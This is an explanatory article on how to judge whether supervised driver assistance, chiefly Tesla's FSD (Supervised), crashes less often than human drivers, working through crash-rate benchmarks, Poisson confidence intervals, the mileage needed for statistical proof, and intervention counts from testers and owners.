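# Is driver assistance safer than the average human driver? What observed driving and crash statistics can show

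## What is being compared, and with which human driver?

Driver assistance systems steer a car and control its speed while a person at the wheel watches the road and takes over when needed. Most carmakers now offer one on at least some models. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Determining whether cars crash less often under these systems than when people drive unaided requires comparing crash rates, and the result depends on which crashes and miles are counted and which human drivers are used for comparison. People who use the systems tend to judge their safety from their own drives, noticing that the car braked early for a pedestrian or held its lane for an hour, but those experiences don't provide a crash rate.

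### What the systems do

Engineers sort automated driving into levels from 0 to 5, defined by the standards body SAE International. Mueller explains them in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, a research body that US insurers fund). At Level 1, a system handles one part of the driving for an extended period. Adaptive cruise control, for example, controls speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead, while lane centring controls steering. A car that runs both together is at Level 2, and its driver must monitor the road throughout. Level 3 systems do all the driving in certain conditions but can require a human to take over. Level 4 systems need no human within their set conditions, such as one city. Level 5 systems would work anywhere, but none exist. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when its sensors indicate that a collision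 is imminent, falls outside these levels because it acts only for a moment.

Level 2 is driver assistance and Level 4 is driverless. In its *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence the company assembled to win approval in Europe, Tesla points out that the SAE level describes how the designer divides responsibility between driver and system. The level doesn't measure skill, so software that can handle roundabouts and unmarked junctions stays at Level 2 for as long as a person must supervise it.

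Level 2 products differ a good deal. Autopilot, Tesla's older system, matches the speed of traffic and helps steer within a marked lane, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Owners use it mostly on highways. FSD (Supervised) also changes lanes, takes exits, responds to traffic lights and turns at city intersections, while a cabin camera tracks the driver's attention. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car slows to a stop. GM's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that GM has mapped, mostly highways, and also uses a camera to check that they are watching. Super Cruise miles therefore involve a different kind of driving from FSD (Supervised) miles.

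Tesla's product names have also changed. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla's marketing use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled buyers and broke state law. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The name survived in other markets, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Avoids A Massive California Ban By Junking Its Most Famous Feature*, although Tesla had begun replacing the formerly standard Autopilot package with Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which controls only speed. FSD (Supervised) keeps its name in the United States but is now "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, a change that Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, attributed to objections from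 the German transport ministry.

### Behaviour, surrogates and crashes

Three kinds of evidence bear on safety. Visible driving behaviour is what a passenger or test official can watch, such as how fast the car reacts, how early it slows for a hazard and how steadily it drives. Surrogate measures are frequent events that analysts count in place of crashes, such as hard braking, near-misses or automatic emergency braking (AEB) activations. Crashes are the outcome people care about, but they are rare. Tesla's dashboard contains all three, with video clips of last-second avoidance, AEB activations per mile and collisions per mile.

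A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by exposure, meaning the amount and kind of driving that produced them. In 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), US police recorded 6,180,241 crashes over 3,294,031 million vehicle miles. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator.) The division gives:

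6,180,241 ÷ 3,294,031 = 1.88 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 533,000 miles.

Crash risk depends on the kind of road as well as the number of miles driven. Freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the driverless taxi company Waymo, cites a 2023 fatality rate 2.7 times higher on other US roads than on freeways. Freeway crash rates also differ by city, and the same study put injury crashes on freeways at 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. In Tesla's 2025 figures for North America, highways supplied 63% of FSD (Supervised) miles but only 46% of the miles people drove by hand in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a raw comparison of those two groups, some of the benefit of driving on highways would therefore look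 like a benefit of the software.

### The severity ladder

"Crash" covers everything from a scraped bumper to a death, so a crash rate means little unless the reader knows how severe a crash must be to count. From least to most severe, the levels are any contact, a police report, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment, an injury and a death. The table uses the 2024 mileage above. Its estimate for crashes with a towed vehicle comes from NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025), and its estimate for all crashes, including unreported ones, comes from the National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit.

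| Severity | US crashes in 2024 | Crashes per million miles | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, unreported included | 13.1 million | 3.98 | 7.07 |
| Police-reported | 6.18 million | 1.88 | 3.32 |
| Passenger vehicle towed, or a pedestrian or cyclist hurt or killed | 2.88 million | 0.87 | no figure |
| Injury | 1.68 million | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 0.011 | 0.017 |

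Tesla classifies a crash as a major collision if an airbag or other single-use restraint deploys. It classifies a crash as minor if no such restraint deploys but the speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. These categories don't correspond exactly to injuries, since a crash can break someone's wrist without setting off an airbag, and an airbag can go off in a crash that hurts no one.

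The last two columns differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company reporting on its own fleet counts each of its cars that is in a crash, so the matching human figure is 3.32. Scanlon and colleagues list several earlier studies that used the equivalent of 1.88 instead. A fleet with 1.88 police-reported crashes per million miles would look average compared with that figure, even though its cars crashed 43% less often than the average vehicle.

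Deaths are the best-recorded crash outcome, and the death rate has been falling. NHTSA counted 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) put the 2025 rate at 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest rate as 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025. Comparing a 2026 fleet with 2024 drivers therefore gives the fleet an advantage unrelated to its software.

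Human crash records are less complete for less severe crashes. Based on NSC's total, police reports miss about 53% of crashes (1 − 6.18 ÷ 13.1), though this estimate is rough because NSC and NHTSA define injuries differently. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* gives two survey estimates, 47% for 1981 and about 30% for 2010. Both rely on people's memory of minor bumps, so the true share could well be higher. Most of the missing crashes involve only property damage. A car with sensors can log bumps that a human driver would never report, so comparing the car's full log with police reports makes human drivers look safer than they are.

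### Four meanings of "the average human"

The most common benchmark is the average over all miles, which the table uses. It includes all drivers, whatever their condition or behavior. Alcohol-impaired driving was involved in 30% of US road deaths in 2024, speeding in 29%, distraction in 8.2% and drowsiness in 1.6%, and some deaths involved more than one of these. The average also includes other types of vehicle, such as motorcycles. Based on the mileage in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, motorcycles covered 0.7% of the miles, but motorcyclists made up 16% of the deaths.

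Alcohol-impaired crashes account for 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, so excluding them lowers the benchmark to 0.83. That is only a rough guide to the death rate for sober driving, because the miles still include those driven drunk and the subtraction also removes sober people whom drunk drivers killed.

The typical driver is safer than the average suggests, because a minority of drivers have most of the crashes in any given period. SHRP 2, the largest US study to put recording equipment in ordinary people's cars, followed 3,546 participants and logged 1,148 crashes, so at least 2,398 participants, about two in three, had none. The median driver's observed crash rate was therefore zero, which no system can beat. Drivers also misjudge how they compare with others. In Nees's survey of 504 people, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, so an owner who says the car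 drives better than average may be underestimating the average driver.

A third benchmark is the attentive, sober driver. The most complete figures come from Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021). He objected that a vehicle that only matches the average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used the SHRP 2 recordings to estimate how often a "model driver", someone sober, rested, attentive and cautious, would crash.

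The difficulty is exposure. Police files do not record how many miles people drive while distracted or tired. The SHRP 2 analysts had dealt with this by sampling 19,732 short stretches of driving in which no crash occurred and coding the driver's condition in each. Distraction appeared in 51.93% of those stretches and in 68.3% of the crashes, and earlier analysis had found that distraction doubled the risk relative to model driving. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of crashes. Goodall could then solve for *b*, the share of all driving that was model driving:

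2 = (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ *b*), which gives *b* = 0.187.

So model driving made up 18.7% of the driving and 12.3% of the crashes. All driving was riskier than model driving by a factor of 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or about 1.5. The overall rate in SHRP 2 was 20.2 crashes per million miles, and 20.2 ÷ 1.5 = 13.5, a third lower. Both rates dwarf the police-reported ones because the equipment also caught low-speed contacts that did no damage. Goodall ran the same sum for other driver states:

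| Driving counted | Crashes per million miles | Difference from all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | 0 |
| Sober | 20.1 | −0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | −0.6% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | −27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | −33% |
| Model driver | 13.5 | −33% |
| Child in rear seat | 6.7 | −67% |

A system with 15 crashes of this kind per million miles would crash 26% less than drivers in general and 11% more than the model driver. The effect of choosing a different human driver also depends on which crash severity is counted. Excluding drunk drivers barely changes the rate for contacts of any severity, but alcohol is involved in nearly a third of deaths. Attention accounts for almost all of the reduction in Goodall's table, partly because distraction was present in half of ordinary driving. The low rate in the last row, for cars with a child in the back seat, presumably reflects who is driving,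 how carefully, and on what trips.

Surveys of what people would tolerate give an even higher standard. Goodall reviews a Tianjin survey by Liu and colleagues, who classed automated vehicles as a tolerable risk once they were 75 to 80% safer than human drivers. That would mean roughly 0.24 to 0.30 deaths per 100 million miles, based on the 2024 US fatality rate. This estimate deserves little weight because the researchers told respondents that US crash rates were about a quarter of their real level.

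For someone deciding whether to switch the system on, the most useful comparison is the fourth, the same owner driving the same car by hand on the same roads. It holds the car's crash protection and the driver's habits constant. Tesla's dashboard partly approximates this comparison by giving separate baselines for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and for older ones without them. But it sorts miles by road class and period rather than by owner, and Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust fleet-wide for weather, traffic or time of day. Tesla's advertised claims that FSD (Supervised) is several times safer than human drivers use a different baseline, the estimated US average.

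### Three separate questions

Arguments about driver assistance often mix up three questions that need different evidence. The first is how well the software drives in particular situations, such as whether it yields at a crosswalk, which people can judge by watching it or setting tests.

Whether a supervised car is safer with the system on depends on both the software and the person watching it, and only crash rates for comparable driving with and without the system can settle the question. Tesla likewise argues that the safety of FSD (Supervised) rests on driver monitoring and driver education as well as on how the car manoeuvres. A driver who catches the software's errors can make up for its weaknesses, but if the driver stops paying attention, the two can do badly together even when the software is good.

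A supervised system's crash record cannot show whether the software would be safe alone, because it leaves out the crashes that the supervisor prevented. Goodall reports that between 2014 and 2018, trained safety drivers testing automated vehicles in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles, about one every 23 miles. Many of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, but the crash record doesn't show which ones. Driverless fleets provide direct evidence. Mueller reports an IIHS study in which Waymo's taxis, with nobody at the wheel, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. FSD (Supervised) by definition always has a responsible person at the wheel, so its crash record cannot provide an equivalent figure, however many miles it covers.

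## How many miles does it take to tell a safer driver from a less safe one?

How reliably we can compare two drivers depends on how many crashes each has had, so the miles needed depend on how often crashes happen. In 2024 the United States had about 170 police-reported crashes for every fatal one. At that ratio, a fleet must drive about 170 times as far to have a given number of fatal crashes as to have the same number of police-reported ones. With too few crashes of either kind, chance can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is.

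### The Poisson model

Suppose a fleet crashes at a true rate of λ per mile and drives n miles. On average it will have μ = λn crashes, but the count over any one stretch of that length may land above or below μ. If crashes happen independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of exactly k crashes follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

If a fleet's expected number of crashes is μ = 5, it has an 18% chance of exactly five crashes, a 12% chance of two or fewer, and a 13% chance of eight or more, with no change in how safely it drives.

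Real crashes don't fit the Poisson model perfectly. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and Tesla checked this with daily collision counts over 304 days in 2025. For FSD (Supervised), the variance was 1.01 to 1.34 times the mean, depending on road class and severity. For Teslas driven by hand on highways, it was 3.7 times the mean for major collisions, so these collisions bunch on particular days, perhaps because of storms or holiday traffic. Tesla switched to a negative binomial model there, which allows for bunching and gives wider margins of error.

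A 95% confidence interval uses the observed number of crashes, x, to give a range of plausible values for μ, the expected number. The method produces a range that includes the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For large counts the interval is roughly x ± 1.96√x. For small counts this approximation is inaccurate, and the exact Poisson interval is needed.

| Crashes counted | Exact 95% interval for μ | Shortcut |
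|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 | 5.2 to 18.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 19.3 to 40.7 |
| 96 | 77.8 to 117.2 | 76.8 to 115.2 |

Dividing the interval for the crash count by the miles driven gives the interval for the crash rate. On North American highways, FSD (Supervised) had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles from January to October 2025, a rate of 0.118 per million miles with an interval of 0.099 to 0.139. On local streets in the first quarter of 2024, it had one major collision in 0.87 million miles, a rate of 1.14 per million with an interval of 0.03 to 6.38. Based on that interval, the system could be far safer or far more dangerous than a human driver. At a given crash rate, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many crashes.

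### The rule of three

A fleet that has recorded no crashes still has an underlying crash rate above zero. With k = 0, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−λn), the chance of no crashes. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the λ that makes this chance 5%, so λn = 2.996. Rounding gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 ÷ n after n miles without a crash. A million miles without a crash therefore rules out rates above about 3 crashes per million miles, but not lower rates.

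The table above uses 3.7 instead of this rule's 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in its upper tail. Tesla recorded no major collisions in 3.41 million miles on arterial roads in early 2024. It uses the two-sided interval, so its upper bound is 1.08 major collisions per million miles rather than 0.88.

### Matching the US death rate

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial that the vehicle survives with probability R, so the chance of n clean miles is R^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

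n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the latest US rate, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement rises to 294 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a car matches a lower death rate.

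These calculations assume that nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles (the 95% upper bound for one event is 4.74, and 4.74 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 435 million). Ten deaths raise it to 1.56 billion miles, over which the benchmark rate would produce 17 deaths.

Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes much longer. For a fleet whose true rate is a fraction A below the human rate H, the formula in Kalra and Paddock simplifies to:

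n = 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. An improvement of 20% takes about 11 billion miles. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion, because the A² in the denominator makes small differences extremely expensive to detect. Halving the death rate takes only about 1.1 billion. The commoner the event, the shorter the distance:

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
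|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the chip company Mobileye and Volvo all calculated their billions of miles using the normal distribution, which is the source of the shortcut above and is inaccurate for low crash counts. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters most for large improvements. The fleet would have only about six deaths in the 1.1 billion miles needed to show a halved death rate, and Kalra and Paddock reserve the normal approximation for more than 30 events. The objection matters little for a 20% improvement, because the 11 billion miles needed to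 show it would include about 99 deaths.

The engineer Peter Bishop wrote on a mailing list that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release. But customers drive far more miles than test fleets. Tesla customers drove 1.91 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in North America in ten months of 2025, or 275 million about every six weeks. A lack of miles no longer prevents a comparison of death rates for the supervised system. However, Tesla's collision study doesn't include the death counts needed for one, because it sorts crashes by whether a restraint deployed, not by whether anyone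 died.

### No collisions in 793,000 miles

Tesla's trained staff drove FSD (Supervised) for 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla reports no major or minor collisions "due to FSD performance". How impressive that is depends on how many collisions ordinary driving would have produced over the same distance. In North America in 2025, people driving Teslas with active safety features by hand had 12,668 major and 38,616 minor collisions in 24,990 million miles:

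51,284 ÷ 24,990 = 2.05 per million miles

2.05 × 0.793 = 1.63 expected collisions

e^(−1.63) = 0.20

A system exactly as safe as those drivers would therefore have a clean record 20% of the time. European roads are safer, and the same document gives 9,171 collisions in 7,826 million miles there, or 1.17 per million. The expected number falls to 0.93 and the chance of a clean record rises to 39%. Tesla's data table gives a longer distance, 993,940 miles, which changes the result only modestly:

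| Benchmark | Expected in 793,000 miles | Chance of none | Expected in 993,940 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-driven Teslas, North America | 1.63 | 20% | 2.04 | 13% |
| Hand-driven Teslas, Europe | 0.93 | 39% | 1.16 | 31% |

By the rule of three, 793,000 miles without a collision put the upper bound on the collision rate at 3.8 per million miles, more than three times the European benchmark. Lowering the bound to the benchmark would take about 2.6 million collision-free miles.

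The phrase "due to FSD performance" could also make a clean record more likely. The benchmark counts every collision, including those that other drivers caused. If half of the expected collisions were someone else's fault and Tesla left them out, the chance of a clean record would be 63%. But Tesla's table lists no collisions of any kind, so the wording may make no difference.

Tesla's European staff also drove 1.95 million miles by hand while collecting training data, again without a collision. At the European customer rate, 2.3 collisions would be expected over that distance. Because the staff had no collisions without the software over twice the distance, their collision-free record with it doesn't show whether the software or the people supervising it deserve the credit. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, considered more than mileage when it approved the system. Its *Explanation of the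 type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs alongside 1.8 million km of European driving data.

### No collisions in 26.0 million miles

European customers produced a much more informative zero. From 10 April to 26 July 2026, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, FSD (Supervised) had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles in the five EU countries that had approved it. Teslas driven by hand there had 88 in 266.8 million. At the hand-driven rate:

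88 ÷ 266.8 × 26.0 = 8.6 expected collisions

e^(−8.6) = 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

The hand-driven rate is itself an estimate. Allowing for that, if both groups were equally safe, the probability of all 88 collisions falling in the hand-driven 91% of the miles would be 0.91 to the power of 88, or roughly 1 in 3,600 with unrounded figures. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.115 collisions per million miles for the group with no collisions, about a third of the hand-driven rate.

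A low collision count doesn't show how much is due to the software, because the supervising driver's attention and the choice of when and where to switch the system on could also lower it. A count of zero also can't give a "times safer" figure, since that would mean dividing by zero. Thai (2026), in *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU*, reports that Tesla nonetheless claimed a highway margin of 8.5 times. Replacing zero collisions with one and rounding down, as Tesla seems to do with its other ratios, gives that figure.

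A small collision count can make a headline misleading even when it isn't zero. Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports one collision with FSD (Supervised) on non-highway roads in Belgium and 150 in Teslas driven by hand. Comparing their safety also requires the distances driven. In the five countries together, hand-driven Teslas covered about 20 times as many non-highway miles as those using FSD. If Belgium were similar, the collision rate per mile would be about 7.7 times as high for hand-driven Teslas, but with only one FSD collision, the uncertainty range would run from 1.4 to about 300 times.

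### How 5.2 became 4.1

Tesla has published its European customer figures three times, and the headline ratio has changed each time. The June figures covered only the Netherlands and included three collisions, which Vasquez warned in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* were too few to be reliable. By late August the total had reached 12 collisions, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026).

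| Data up to (2026) | Miles with FSD (Supervised) | Collisions | Expected at hand-driven rate | Tesla's ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 14.7 million | 3 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 to 17 |
| 26 July | 40.8 million | 6 | 31.7 | 5.2 | 2.4 to 14 |
| 24 August | 63.4 million | 12 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 to 8.0 |

The ratio is the expected count divided by the observed count, and the range comes from the exact Poisson interval for the observed count. The calculation doesn't account for the small uncertainty in the hand-driven rate or for the larger share of highway miles among those driven with the system.

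The fall from 5.2 to 4.1 is well within these ranges. Six of the 12 collisions came in the last 36% of the miles. If the true rate had stayed the same, six or more would have fallen there about 23% of the time. Highway collisions went from none to three over the same weeks, so a ratio based on a handful of collisions can shift a lot in a month. In the August figures, the system still has a clearly lower collision rate than hand driving overall. On non-highway roads, it had nine collisions against 25 expected, which gives a range of 1.5 to 6.1 for the ratio of expected to actual collisions. In June, the non-highway figures alone, three collisions against five expected, could not have ruled out equal safety.

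Definitions of an incident vary too. In June the RDW wrote that customers had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents", while Tesla listed three collisions in 23.6 million km. The RDW doesn't define "relevant", but its threshold is presumably higher than Tesla's.

### Pooling across software versions

The Poisson calculations assume a constant crash rate, but Tesla updates its software while the miles accumulate. On urban collector roads, the busier streets within towns, major collisions fell from 0.672 per million miles in 2024 to 0.383 in 2025, a 43% drop that would rarely happen by chance. Pooling the two years gives 215 collisions in 501 million miles, or 0.429 per million, which matches neither year's rate. Tesla attributes the drop to software updates and points out that hand-driven Teslas showed no similar improvement. If Tesla is right, including older miles makes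 the current system look worse than it is. But mileage also grew about 4.5-fold, bringing in new drivers and new places, so the updates may explain only part of the drop.

Pooling software versions can also hide a release that made things worse. Counting only the newest version avoids that problem but leaves few crashes to analyze. In October 2025, FSD (Supervised) had 15 major collisions in 13.0 million miles on local streets, or 1.16 per million, compared with 0.49 over the previous nine months and 1.03 for Teslas driven by hand that month. If the rate had not changed, the chance of a cluster that large would be just under 1%. But Tesla's table has 32 combinations of quarter and road class, so one such cluster somewhere in it would not be surprising. Tesla warns against reading much into individual quarters with small counts.

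Kalra and Paddock's method can also be used to estimate how long a bad update could go unnoticed. If the baseline is 0.383 major collisions per million miles on urban collectors, a release that doubled the rate would be detectable after about 32 million miles, less than a month of North American driving at the 2025 pace. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 480 million miles, more than the fleet drove on those roads in ten months. Counting minor collisions instead would reduce the miles needed to detect a 20% increase to about 180 million.

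Combining miles from different regions raises the same problem. According to Vasquez, Tesla says the Dutch release, version 14.2.2.5, "differs substantially" from the American software, partly because it monitors the driver more strictly. The billions of American miles therefore can't simply be added to the European total. The RDW must approve each update before Tesla installs it, which gives analysts a clearer record of which version was in use for which miles.

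## What can a driver learn from their own experience of the system?

Most people with an opinion of FSD (Supervised) formed it in one car, driven perhaps 12,000 miles a year. That is enough to learn how often a driver has to correct the software's mistakes, but far too little to learn how often the system crashes.

### A year without a crash

The hand-driven Teslas in Tesla's North American figures had 12,668 major collisions in 24,990 million miles over ten months:

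24,990 million ÷ 12,668 = 1.97 million miles per major collision

1.97 million ÷ 12,000 = 164 years of driving per major collision

Round that to one collision in 2 million miles and imagine two systems. System A crashes as often as the hand-driven Teslas, and system B crashes twice as often. Under the Poisson model the chance of a crash-free year is e^(−μ):

System A: μ = 12,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.006, and e^(−0.006) = 99.4%

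System B: μ = 0.012, and e^(−0.012) = 98.8%

Dividing the first chance by the second gives 1.006. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another, and a ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help at all. An owner who starts out thinking the two systems equally likely should think A barely more likely after a clean year, and longer records help slowly:

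| Crash-free driving | Chance with A | Chance with B | Ratio | Belief in A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (12,000 miles) | 99.4% | 98.8% | 1.006 | 50.1% |
| 10 years | 94.2% | 88.7% | 1.06 | 51.5% |
| 60 years | 69.8% | 48.7% | 1.43 | 59% |
| 500 years (6 million miles) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 20 | 95% |

Even if a system were ten times as dangerous as A, 94% of its owners would go a year without a crash, not counting minor collisions. Including minor collisions raises the one-year ratio only to 1.025.

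A collision shifts the odds much more than a clean year does. It is about twice as likely with B as with A, so it doubles the odds of B, and it would take about 115 clean years to cancel that out. But this is still modest evidence. An owner who had thought A and B equally likely would now put the probability of B at 67%, or lower if another driver ran into the car.

### What a single failure can prove

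A driver's crash-free miles are consistent with almost any plausible crash rate, but a single failure shows that the system can fail in that way. If the software runs a red light once, no number of smooth trips afterwards shows that it can't do so again, though an update might fix the problem.

An owner can also learn roughly how often a failure happens, if it happens often enough. By the rule of three, driving 12,000 miles, about a year's worth, without a given failure suggests that it happens less than about once in 4,000 miles on that owner's roads. A failure much more frequent than that will probably turn up within the year. Major collisions are about 500 times rarer than once in 4,000 miles, too rare for one owner to measure this way.

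Drivers discover failures tied to a particular kind of place sooner, because each visit tests the system again. *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a University of Queensland team used a Tesla Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. At school zones and other time-restricted speed limits, the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time, so a parent who drives past a school twice a day would notice the problem within a week.

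*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be found something similar on six cycle streets, where cyclists have priority and cars may not overtake them. FSD did not show the correct 30 km/h limit on any of the six, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists. If it got the limit wrong on only 60% of such streets, it would get all six wrong less than 5% of the time (0.6^6 = 0.047). Six streets are enough to show that the error is common, as long as the group didn't pick awkward ones, but they don't provide a crash rate. The group also found that the cars often yielded to cyclists without being forced to, which the headline leaves out.

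### When an intervention prevents a crash

Suppose an owner takes over once in 5,000 miles and feels sure that a major collision would have followed. If the owner is right, the software alone would have such a collision about once in 5,000 miles, nearly 400 times as often as hand-driven Teslas. One event is a tiny sample, with an exact Poisson interval of 0.03 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be between one per 900 miles and one per 200,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is ten times the hand-driven rate, which is strong evidence against letting the software drive unsupervised. It isn't evidence against supervised use, because the collision didn't happen with the owner supervising.

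An owner who takes over can't be certain what would have happened otherwise. The software might have braked half a second later, the other driver might have swerved, or the contact might have been too light to set off an airbag. Careful drivers also take over before they can be sure they need to, so they will make more unnecessary interventions than careless ones. In one of Zheng's examples, the car ahead stopped near a railway crossing and Zheng had to slam on the brakes. Zheng writes only that the Tesla "could have ended up stopped on the tracks". An engineer with the sensor log could replay the scene with the software left in control, but an owner can't do that from memory.

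The owner doesn't need to be certain, though. At one intervention per 5,000 miles, the software alone would match the hand-driven rate only if about one intervention in 395 had really prevented a major collision:

5,000 ÷ 1,970,000 = 0.25%, or 1 in 395

If even 10% of interventions prevented a crash, the software alone would crash about 40 times as often as a human driver. Frequent interventions are therefore strong evidence that the software is unsafe to use unsupervised, unless nearly all of them are unnecessary.

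### Published intervention counts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has cited a count compiled by volunteers as proof of progress. Tesla owners record problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them to the public FSD Community Tracker, which gives weekly recognition to the top contributors (Fortune, 2025). The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if it involved a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. It counts choosing the wrong lane as non-critical.

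In July 2025, the tracker showed about 340 miles per critical disengagement. By June 2026, the figure was about 1,950 for version 14 of the software, according to Roth's blog analysis, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. At that rate, the software alone would match hand-driven Teslas only if about one in 1,000 critical disengagements had prevented a major collision.

Roth divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements for each collision. That ratio counts only the collisions that supervising drivers failed to prevent, so it doesn't show how many disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver hadn't taken over. Roth also estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when it was averaging around 30,000 city miles per disengagement, equivalent to about 48,000 miles on the tracker's mix of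 roads. Version 14 would have to improve about 25-fold to reach that.

The tracker's sample is small and self-selected. Roth found data for 387 testers, who tend to be experienced and keen, and who decide when to switch the system on. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement on a handful of drives by early-access users. The figure then fell steeply as more people got the software, and some observers thought the software had become much worse. To test whether inexperienced users caused the drop, Roth excluded testers with under 50 miles, but the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point. Roth concludes that the early figure was mostly luck, which seems right.

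Professional testers choose their roads deliberately and follow a common rule for taking over, but they drive far fewer miles. AMCI Testing (2024), an automotive research firm, sent its drivers more than 1,000 miles through city streets, two-lane rural highways, mountain roads and freeways on version 12.5. They had to intervene more than 75 times, or once every 13 miles. The tracker recorded one critical disengagement per 209 miles on version 12.6.4, a slightly later release. Much of that 16-fold gap probably comes from differences in what the two count. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* calls for regulators to define an intervention.

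AMCI's latest test, also over 1,000 miles, took place in fair weather. The firm found much better vehicle control, but navigation errors still forced unexpected takeovers, according to Cannon (2026) in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*. Cannon gives no intervention count to compare with the one from 2024.

The most extreme reports differ even more. Zheng's team never completed a trip without intervening, while *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports on a Model 3 owner known for long-distance drives.

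| Who drove | Software or date | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMCI Testing's professionals | Version 12.5, 2024 | Interventions needed for safety | One per 13 miles |
| Tracker volunteers (Roth) | Version 13.2.9 | Critical disengagements | One per 395 miles |
| Tracker volunteers (Roth) | Version 14, June 2026 | Critical disengagements | One per 1,950 miles |
| Queensland researchers (Zheng) | 2026 | Safety-critical events, including errors that needed no takeover | Over 500 in 100-plus days |
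| One owner (Richman) | 2026 | Interventions of any kind | None in 20,000 miles |

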